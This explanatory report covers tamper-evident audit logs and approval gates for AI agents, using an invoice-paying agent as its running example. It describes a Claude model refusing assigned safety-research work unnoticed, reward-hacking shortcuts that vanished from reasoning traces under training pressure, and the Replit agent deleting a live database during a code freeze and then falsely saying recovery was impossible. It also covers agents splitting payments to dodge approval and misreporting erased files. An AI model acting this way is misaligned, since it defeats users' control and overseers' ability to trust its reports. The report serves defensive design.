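A builder can apply the proposition before writing any code by listing the fields each rule depends on and checking that the entry contains them. This works only for structural policies, Nian and colleagues' term for rules that a program can check mechanically. They do not say how much fidelity or coverage a given deployment needs. For payments above the approval threshold, incomplete coverage seems hard to defend.

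### Three places to capture the record

The facts in the entry can come from the agent's own account of its work, from the harness that runs it, or from the system that receives the action, here the bank. Each source gives a different, incomplete view of what happened.

| Capture point | Best evidence of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Reasons, doubts and work left undone | Whatever the model misread or omitted |
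| The harness | Exact tool calls, versions, rule checks and refused attempts | Actions by another route, and what happened after the request left |
| The receiving system | What really took effect | The invoice, the reasons, the refused attempts, and which agent acted if several share a login |

Suppose a forged invoice persuades the agent that supplier 418 has a new bank account. The agent will write "paid supplier 418" in its summary, which will be wrong for the same reason the payment was. Most of its 20 wrong payments a day will be misrecorded in this way. In the terms of the previous section, a record written by the agent lacks independence, even if the agent is honest. If the agent is dishonest, or somebody else's instructions have taken it over, the record also lacks integrity. Offices learned this from clerks who both handled the money and kept the only record of it.

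The agent's account is still worth keeping, because a log of tool calls doesn't show work the agent didn't do. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a case in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. A log of tool calls would have shown only that Claude was working, and Anthropic didn't discover the refusals until three days later, when somebody reviewed the notebook by hand.

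The harness should write the main record because it handles every tool call before the call takes effect, and a builder can deny the agent any access to the log. But the harness records requests rather than final outcomes, and a payment tool can return "OK" for a transfer that the bank later rejects. It also captures very little of what the agent does through a web browser or a script the agent wrote and ran.

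This is why the firm also needs the bank's record. If the harness logged 2,000 payments on Tuesday and the bank statement lists 2,003, at least three payments left by a route the harness didn't log. The firm has to match payments by reference, payee and amount, because one unlogged payment and one logged payment that failed would cancel out in the totals. Firms have long reconciled their cash books with bank statements in this way, and it is probably the easiest test of complete mediation available.

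Which party is being governed depends on the dispute. The harness is a neutral recorder in a dispute between the firm and its agent. But if the dispute is between the firm and an unpaid supplier, the harness belongs to the firm, so the bank's copy carries more weight.

### What recording costs, and whether blocking matters more

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of measurements, each from software that members of their group built. For the first, which concerns how agents are built now, their scanner examined the code of six well-known open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Tools that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64%. They argue that a system with flaws like these is unlikely to produce a trustworthy record.

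That seems right, but there are reasons for some caution about the number. It counts security weaknesses, so any conclusion about the state of the records is only an inference, and just 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 raw findings for OpenClaw, then classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions broad permissions by design.

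The second set is more useful to a builder. Aegis is a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed record in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, 2,000 payments a day would add about 17 seconds in total.

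Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attacks were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. If the false-alarm rate carried over from the database queries and file reads in the test, Aegis would hold up about 24 correct payments a day at the invoice firm. It recorded the immediate executor well but only part of the chain of delegation, the field that firms with many agents need most.

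The third set covers what an investigator can do when the logs are missing. One method hides a statistical signal, tied to a secret key, in each agent's choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it managed 21% to 24%, against at most 4% for rival methods. That accuracy might suggest where to look first, but it is far too low to establish blame. The method also works only on text that a model generated, so an action such as a bank transfer carries no signal.

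Nian and colleagues argue that a builder does not have to choose between blocking a bad payment and being able to explain it, because a program that checks calls before they run also produces the record. They are responding to the objection that blocking matters more. They reply that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and an override by a person needs a record of who made it.

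The reply is persuasive about cost, but whether it is right about importance depends on the harm. If a transfer is irreversible, a log will not bring the money back, and the firm should spend its first week on the gate. But a good forgery meets every rule that the gate checks. Once a supplier complains, only the record can show which other payments went to the same account, and the firm may still be able to stop the latest of them. Nobody has yet shown all the parts working together. Nian and colleagues tested each part separately and did not carry out a complete audit of a deployed system.

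### Duties to keep logs

The Singapore consensus of 2026 sets out ten principles for managing agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on it, including AI companies, academics and government safety institutes. Its auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. The agent's developer builds the logging, which should cover inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes and reasoning. The firm deploying the agent protects the logs and connects them to its alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordination layer must keep the trail coherent. This last duty is valuable because each company could otherwise have a perfect log of its own part while nobody could follow, for example, a payment from end to end.

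The consensus is not legally binding. The EU's AI Act is, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

| Provision | Who | Duty | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, the company that makes the system | Build it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | Six months |
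| Article 26(6) | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | Six months |

Both retention periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change them. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. A provider of a hiring agent could therefore comply with the article's wording while leaving the prompt version out of its log, and then be unable to answer questions from an applicant's lawyer.

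Six months is also short. The typical fraud in ACFE's sample lasted a year before anyone noticed it, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first half of the evidence by then. Keeping everything for longer conflicts with the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. Recording pointers to documents instead of copies eases this conflict, because a firm can delete a document and keep the entry that shows it existed.

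These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed most of the high-risk obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Builders have little reason to wait, because they can't recreate logs later if they didn't keep them at the time.

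### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

Suppose the agent sends a supplier two payments of 4,000 euros instead of one of 8,000. If the supplier asked for two instalments, this is at worst a mistake. If the agent split the sum to stay below the approval threshold, it evaded a control. The tool calls are identical in both cases, so an investigator will want to read the agent's reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

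A trace in which the agent plans to avoid the threshold is strong evidence. A trace with no such plan is much weaker evidence, because a model can act on considerations it never writes down. How often this happens depends partly on training, and an accident at Google gives an idea of how large the effect of training is.

Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Google penalised such shortcuts, and in one training run the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts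 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the reasoning by searching for those terms would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, so the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The run was small and fed into no released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the penalty is the likely cause, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run Google examined, where the penalty could not reach the reasoning.

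Anthropic tries not to train on a model's reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide it, but it has repeatedly done so by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, and traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training tasks. The company froze changes to those tasks for about a month in April and rebuilt the system. It later estimated, in figures quoted by thezvi, that the leak affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. It has also admitted that, more than once, it thought it had removed almost every source of leakage and then found another. Redwood Research's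 *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that one of the errors went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

A firm that rents a model cannot detect any of this from the traces, so it should ask whether the developer ever scored them during training. The firm may not get the full traces either, which developers withhold partly to stop competitors from training copies of the model on them.

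If a court or a newspaper uses a committee's frank minutes against its members, the next set will probably record only that "the committee discussed the matter", and the members will have the real discussion off the record. Committee members do this deliberately, but a model can learn to leave things out without intending to, because training reinforces whatever scores well. When the score covers the reasoning, a trace that omits a shortcut scores better than one that mentions it.

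A firm can still use traces to investigate, as long as it does not use the findings to score the traces. If a trace shows the agent splitting payments to avoid approval, the firm can cap the weekly total for each supplier. If it trains the model itself, it can penalise split payments, which it can find from the tool calls alone. Rewriting the prompt until the suspicious sentences stop appearing is riskier, because it may put pressure on the trace as scoring does, though more weakly. The firm would then have to check the payments to find out whether the agent had stopped splitting them or had only stopped mentioning it.

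## Making the record hard to alter but possible to correct

Paper offices kept bound ledgers with numbered pages, so a torn-out page left a gap, and erasures left marks. Scientists keep laboratory notebooks in much the same way to prove when they had an idea, sometimes having a notary stamp them regularly. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, pointed out that such methods assume that tampering leaves visible signs and that an impartial outsider has seen the record.

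The first assumption fails for a file on a disk. Suppose an administrator changes a payment in the invoice agent's log from 7,840 euros to 2,840, so that it appears to have needed no approval. The edited file looks normal. The builder therefore has to add a way to detect tampering, and still needs the outsider.

### From numbered pages to a hash chain

The fingerprint that the log already stores for each invoice is called a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Haber and Stornetta require that the code be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same code.

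A separate hash for each entry reveals a changed digit but not a missing entry. A hash chain reveals both, because it computes each code from the new entry Xᵢ and the previous code together (‖ means "joined to"):

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

A toy function can compute each entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 10, adding the payment amount, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

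| Entry | Amount | Code in the log | Code after changing entry 3 to 2,840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 450 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7,840 | 90 | 37 |
| 4 | 90 | 20 | 72 |
| 5 | 310 | 25 | 60 |

If the administrator changes only the amount, the check on entry 3 fails, because recomputing its code gives 37 and the log contains 90. If the administrator also replaces the 90 with 37, entry 3 passes but entry 4 fails, because its recomputed code is 72 and the log contains 20. If the administrator rewrites all three codes, the file passes every internal check. But an auditor who wrote down the final code last night can still detect the change, because that code was 25 and the file now ends in 60.

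The chain thus makes it enough to protect one short code instead of the whole log, but somebody other than the administrator has to hold that code. The chain also needs a real hash function. With the toy one, the administrator could change 7,840 to 4,930 without changing any code, because the two amounts differ by 30 × 97.

Haber and Stornetta designed their chain to work even if the time-stamping service is dishonest. Each certificate contains details of the previous customer's request, so the service cannot backdate a document without contradicting certificates that other customers already hold. The remaining attack is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

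For a business, they suggested adding the hash of every document to a daily log and time-stamping only the log. This works well for records that nobody has a reason to falsify until later, because the stamp already exists by the time a company learns which invoice is incriminating. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows its then-current hash printed in the *New York Times* in 2018.

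Time-stamps can also expire. If somebody breaks the hash function, every old stamp that relies on it comes into doubt. A firm can prevent this by stamping the old certificates again with a stronger function before the old one is broken. A firm that keeps logs for ten years should plan to do this at least once.

### Proving one entry among a million

Checking a chain is slow. To prove that an entry belongs to it, the firm must supply something for every entry between that one and the code the auditor holds. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), estimated that a chain of 80 million events might need an 800-megabyte proof for one randomly chosen event. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes. It used a version of the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With eight payments, the tree looks like this:

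```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h5678
          /   \          /   \
        h12   h34      h56   h78
        / \   / \      / \   / \
       h1 h2 h3 h4    h5 h6 h7 h8
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to confirm that payment 3 is in the log. The firm supplies the payment and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then

1. hashes the payment to get h3
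2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234
4. combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof. If anyone has changed the payment, the last comparison fails. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in all. With one entry per payment, the invoice agent would take two years to write a million entries.

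The auditor also has to know that today's log extends yesterday's. If the log had six payments yesterday, its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today the firm supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor computes both days' roots from them. If each matches the root recorded for that day, the first six payments are unchanged. The supplied hashes are called a consistency proof, which takes at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

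Crosby and Wallach extended the tree in a way that suits approval rules particularly well. Each node can also carry the highest payment below it, and the node's hash includes that amount. An auditor who asks for every payment above 5,000 euros gets the list with proof that it is complete, because the firm may skip a branch only if its highest payment is 5,000 euros or less. The firm must choose which summaries like this to include when it creates the log. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since the prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and at that rate a day's invoices would take just over a second.

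### Who holds the other copy

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular root can safely tamper with everything it covers. An operator can also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a supplier, which security engineers call a split view. Each log passes every check, so the fraud is discovered only when the auditor and the supplier compare roots.

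Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, faces this problem. A certificate is a file in which a certification authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, so a wrongly issued one can help an impostor pose as a bank. Authorities submit their certificates to the logs, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks a log's signed timestamp. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a log operator can defeat the auditing by showing different views to different clients, so users must trust each log. Kong (2026) still lists this as a weakness in *CTng*.

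The usual answer is to use a witness, an independent party that stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Witnesses do not examine the entries, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, so a firm can use them without disclosing its suppliers' details.

A single witness can establish that the log it sees only grows, but it takes several to rule out a split view, in which the operator shows different logs to different readers. If there are N witnesses and a reader requires M signatures, two conflicting logs can both be accepted only if at least 2M − N witnesses sign both, which honest witnesses never do. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, an operator would have to corrupt at least five. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, noted that this protection fails if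 the people who rely on the log and the people who monitor it trust different sets of witnesses.

The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them, so they don't amount to 15 fully independent witnesses. To prevent a forger from picking friendly witnesses, Haber and Stornetta proposed an early solution of using the document's hash to select them at random. If a tenth of the pool is corrupt and each document needs 12 witnesses, a forger would have to try about 10¹² versions of the document before drawing 12 accomplices.

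A simpler arrangement would be enough for the invoice firm. It could send the latest root and the number of entries to its external auditor, its bank and a large supplier, none of which has much reason to help the firm's administrator alter the record.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an entry existed when the outsiders received the root and that nobody has changed it since. But the entry could have been false from the beginning. If a forgery misled the agent into recording "paid supplier 418", the chain will preserve the error, and only an outside source, such as the supplier, can reveal it.

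An action may also be missing from the log. Sequence numbers help reveal such omissions, as they did on pre-printed cheques, provided that the log's writer does not issue them. If the payment tool numbers each payment and the log skips from 5,201 to 5,203, somebody can ask what happened to 5,202. A payment made through another route has no number, so the firm still has to match its log against the bank statement. A stronger remedy is for the payment system to refuse any transfer that lacks a signed receipt from the log, as browsers do with certificates under Certificate Transparency.

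Finally, an administrator can delete the latest entries in a log before anyone outside the firm has seen them. In the toy example, deleting entries 4 and 5 leaves three entries that pass every check. The number of entries at risk depends on how often the firm sends its root to outsiders, which engineers call anchoring. If the firm logs 2,000 payments spread evenly over an eight-hour day, daily anchoring leaves up to 2,000 entries at risk, hourly anchoring up to 250, and anchoring every minute about four. The firm should send a root even when there are no new entries, so that outsiders can treat a missing message as a warning.

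### Horizon, and the presumption that computers are right

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office in Britain, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office held the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, responsible for them. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 incorrect prosecutions, and many subpostmasters went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

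The main failure was that the records were not independent. The accusers' own contractor kept them and could alter them, and the accused had no equivalent copy. A hash chain kept by Fujitsu would not have solved this, because Fujitsu could have added its own entries and the chain would still have been valid. If each branch had signed its entries with its own key and kept the daily root, a subpostmaster could have shown that an entry came from outside the branch.

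Software faults are harder to expose this way, because a branch might sign a wrong total in good faith. Subpostmasters reconciled their accounts by counting the cash and comparing it with the total on the screen. Reconciliation shows that two records disagree but not which is wrong, and the Post Office assumed it was the cash.

The courts made a similar assumption. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. After section 69 was repealed, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The defence could rebut the presumption only with evidence about a system that the other side controlled.

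In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on the presumption. The ministry's main worry about reform is delay, since so many prosecutions involve some kind of computer record. Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. One from February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have reinstated section 69. A milder one from March, also on Parallel Parliament, would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

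The presumption was still in force when the Lords debated the bill on 10 March 2026, and peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. One peer welcomed this approach but complained that it left the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. Lord Beamish said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon and was now opposing an appeal over Capture, an earlier system that ran from floppy disks. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

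A builder can partly answer that question in advance. The firm can send each supplier an inclusion proof with every payment and agree to disclose the software versions and known faults in a dispute. Both measures are cheap and would make the firm's log more persuasive, even in a court that did not presume it was reliable.

### Correcting an entry without erasing it

Honest records contain mistakes too, and a log that nobody may edit needs another way to fix them. The bookkeeper's reversing entry works here too. Suppose the agent sends 1,200 euros to supplier 481 but records it under supplier 418:

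| Entry | Supplier 418 | Supplier 481 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1,200 | | Original entry |
| 702 | −1,200 | | Reverses 640: wrong supplier number |
| 703 | | 1,200 | Replaces 640 |
| Total | 0 | 1,200 | |

The correcting entry should state who made it, why, and who approved it. The agent should not be able to write one alone, because it could then hide its own errors. Horizon's support staff presumably had good reasons to repair some branch accounts. If they had only been able to add reversing entries that carried their names and appeared on the subpostmaster's screen, they could have made those repairs without putting the rest of the record in doubt.

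In a paper ledger, a bookkeeper can pencil "see 702" beside the old line, but adding a note to entry 640 in the log would break the chain. The program that displays the log therefore has to search for later corrections and show them next to the original. Otherwise an investigator or another agent may believe entry 640 without seeing that it was corrected.

### When the law requires deletion

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, which can conflict with keeping a log that nobody can erase. For invoices the conflict is limited, because the right does not cover data that the firm must keep by law, such as tax records, or that it needs for legal claims. Companies do not have this right, although a sole trader's bank details are personal data.

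Where the right does apply, a Merkle tree lets the firm delete an entry's content and keep its 32-byte hash without breaking any proof about the other entries. Crosby and Wallach show how an operator can use the summaries in the tree to delete old events and prove that it deleted only those that met an agreed rule.

The leftover hash can still reveal the deleted content. If the entry contained only a supplier's name, anyone with the list of 3,000 suppliers could hash every name and find the match in well under a second. The builder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and deleting that number along with the content.

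Another method is to encrypt each person's data under a separate key, put only the encrypted version in the log and destroy the key when the person asks for deletion. The hashes remain valid, and the data become unreadable even in backups that the firm can't easily edit. But this method has several limits:

- Every copy of the key has to go, including those in backups.
- Anyone who has already decrypted the data may have kept a copy. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, in *Vanish*, describe how third parties cache and archive personal data without the owner's knowledge. The agent's own memory is an easy copy to forget.
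- The encrypted data stay in the log, so a future break in the encryption would expose them.
- The unencrypted fields, such as the time and the amount, may still identify the person.

Whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure probably depends on how convincingly the firm can show that nobody can recover the data. Deleting data can also hide wrongdoing, so somebody should approve each deletion request and the log should record that approval.

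### A proposed format for agents

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Every record has twelve mandatory fields:

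| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | The record's identity and its link to the previous one |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | The time and the run |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` | Which agent acted, and how well the system had verified its identity |
| `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` | What the agent did and what came of it |
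| `record_phase` | Whether the record dates from before, during or after the action |

The last field improves on the March version, which accepted a log written entirely after the fact. Such a log is no evidence that a check could have stopped anything. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft now requires one record before any movement of money and expects a second afterwards. The added load is small. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds per record with a digital signature, and the draft's own example uses six records for one £500 payment. At six records per payment, the invoice firm would write 12,000 records a day, or very roughly 20 megabytes.

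The format has significant gaps. It bans raw inputs and outputs and stores only a hash of the details sent to a tool. This protects privacy, but an auditor cannot use the mandatory fields alone to check a rule about payments above 5,000 euros. The firm must keep the payee and the amount in a separate system, and the hash proves very little if that system loses them. The mandatory fields also omit the model's identity and the person the agent acts for.

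The chain restarts with each session, so deleting a whole session breaks no link in any other. Cutting off the end of a session is almost as easy to hide, because the draft treats a session without a closing record as a probable crash. Sharif recommends, but does not require, storing each session's final hash in a separate append-only system, which would help with both problems. A builder could also include each session's final hash in the first record of the next.

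The draft also makes independent recording mostly optional. Agents at the two lowest trust levels may write their own records, and at higher levels the draft only recommends a separate recorder. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a competing draft, the log's operator signs the entries instead of the agent, but readers must then trust the operator. *CLL* (2026) adds witnesses, so readers can check the order of records and when each existed without relying on whoever produced them.

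The riskiest gap in Sharif's draft is that it does not require a signature from whoever authorises a deletion. To comply with the GDPR, the draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that contains the old record's hash, and tells the checking program to accept the resulting break in the chain. An administrator could therefore blank out an embarrassing payment, give data protection as the reason and still pass the check. A safer design would accept a tombstone only if someone other than the administrator approves that particular deletion in a later, signed entry.

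## Requiring approval before an action

A tamper-evident log can show who paid the wrong supplier, but only after the money has left the account. A gate, the technical counterpart of a cheque's countersignature, blocks an action until a stated condition is met. For large payments, that condition is usually a person's approval. A gate is useful only if every payment has to go through it, a property called complete mediation. From here on, this report assumes that the invoice firm's gate has this property.

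### One payment through the gate

The agent wants to pay supplier 418 the 7,840 euros on invoice 2291, which is above the firm's 5,000-euro threshold.

1. At 10:42:07 the agent submits a form with fixed fields: payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number.
2. A short program compares the form with the firm's rules. It can allow the payment, refuse it or hold it for a person, and it holds this one.
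3. The gate sends a question to M. Okafor, the finance manager, with the invoice, the order and the delivery note attached.
4. Okafor approves at 11:15:32. The gate issues an approval that contains Okafor's identity, the time and a hash of the completed form.
5. The approval is valid for one payment and expires at five o'clock that day.
6. The payment tool hashes the form it is about to send. It refuses if the hash differs from the one in the approval, if the approval has expired, or if an earlier payment has used it.
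7. The tool marks the approval as used and then sends the payment, which the bank accepts at 11:15:35.
8. The harness logs the form, the rule, the approval and the bank's reply.

In step 7, the tool marks the approval as used before it sends the payment. If it crashes between the two, Okafor only has to approve the payment again. In the reverse order, a crash could leave a valid approval for a payment that had already gone out, and the agent might pay twice.

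The hash in step 4 ties the approval to the exact details on the form, much as a cheque specifies the payee and amount. Suppose Okafor had approved only "pay invoice 2291", and somebody updated the supplier's bank details while the payment tool was down. The approval would then cover a transfer to an account that Okafor never saw. Details can also change without any dishonesty, for example if the agent rereads a blurred scan and corrects the amount. With the hash, the gate has to ask again after any change to the form. The expiry time covers changes outside the form. Okafor approved the payment assuming that the goods were in the storeroom and the invoice was unpaid, which may no longer be true a week later.

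Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built an approval gate for agents that run commands and edit files on a computer. The first version tied each approval to a description of the action and did not check the file that would actually run. The test set had 31 attempts to change an action after its approval or to misuse the approval itself. Adding a check on the file's exact contents raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another early version let an approval be used more than once and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%.

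The hash protects only the form's contents, and Okafor still has to judge the request from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking software build whose approval prompt doesn't show what the command will do to the user's files. The agent may not have this information either. In one case, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The firm should therefore generate Okafor's screen from the form and the firm's own records, without using the agent's summary. A line such as "bank details changed two days ago" would probably affect Okafor's decision more than anything on the invoice.

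If Okafor doesn't answer, the gate has to treat the silence as a refusal. Otherwise the control would be weakest when the manager is ill or has eighty other requests waiting, and the log would contain approvals that nobody gave. The firm can send a wrongly refused payment the next day but may never recover one it shouldn't have sent. Jing's system denies an unanswered request after a fixed time and attributes the denial to no individual. This seems right, because "Okafor refused" would be a false entry. Suppliers will be paid late when no approver is available, so the firm needs a deputy with the same authority and an alert for requests that are about to expire.

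A gate should also fail closed, which means refusing actions when the control itself is broken or unreachable. Jing ran 32 tests with deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file or a log that could not accept entries, on a gate designed to do this, and it failed closed in 87.5% of them. When eight programs wrote to the log at once, 31% of the records disappeared without any error message. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each write then took about four and a half times as long.

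### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had forbidden the agent to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" when the agent deleted the project's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had disregarded eleven warnings in capital letters.

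The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, according to a post by Lemkin quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's beginners' documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, SaaStr would have given up on data it could have restored within minutes. The agent's claim that it "panicked" deserves the same suspicion.

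The code freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, and the agent had credentials to delete its contents. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in such apps, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. The most important was to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so an agent working on the app has no access to live data. This protects the data even if the model ignores every instruction. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which the user can discuss the project with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted it would enforce a freeze.

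The invoice firm can likewise either write "ask before paying more than 5,000 euros" in the prompt or give the agent credentials that don't allow such a payment without approval.

Jing tested the written version on three recent models: Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Jing instructed each model to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had it judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations. That figure overstates the danger where a person is available to answer, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might grant its own request. The models were also inconsistent. Even with their randomness set to its minimum, the five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, so a model could permit an operation on one run and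 not on another.

### Choosing which payments to hold

The simplest policy is to ask a person to approve every payment. The table compares this with asking only about the riskiest payments. The review times, catch rates and number of errors in the riskiest group are assumptions.

| | All 2,000 payments | Riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Time per day | 16.7 hours | 5 hours |
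| Errors in the group | 20 | 16 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 30% | 75% |
| Errors caught | 6 | 12 |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.36 | 2.4 |

The smaller review finds twice as many errors in less than a third of the time. It still misses eight a day, four in the group reviewed and four among the 1,900 payments that nobody looked at.

The result depends heavily on the ranking. If the 100 ranked riskiest contained only 8 of the 20 errors, reviewers would catch 6, the same as with the full review, but in 5 hours instead of 16.7. On average, 100 chosen at random would contain one error. Useful signals for the ranking include a new supplier, recently changed bank details, an unusual amount, and an order that doesn't match the delivery note. A program can compute all of these without a model.

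The firm also needs to know how many errors it is letting through in the payments it doesn't review. If reviewers spend one more hour a day on 20 randomly chosen payments from the other 1,900, they will check 5,000 a year. At four errors per 1,900, about ten of those will be wrong, and at a 75% catch rate reviewers will notice about eight. The firm could tell from this sample if the ranking had become much worse, but not quickly.

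A reasonable set of tiers for this firm might look like this:

| Tier | What falls into it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | Up to 5,000 euros, regular supplier, unchanged bank details, matching documents | Fixed checks pass |
| One approver | Above 5,000 euros, a new supplier, or documents that disagree | The finance manager approves |
| Two approvers | Above 50,000 euros, or new bank details for a supplier | Two people approve separately |
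| Closed to the agent | The agent's own limits, the list of approvers, the log | The agent cannot request it at all |

The tiers reflect how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it belongs in a high tier because every later payment to that supplier depends on it. New versions of the agent need a release review, which is an approval step on a slower schedule.

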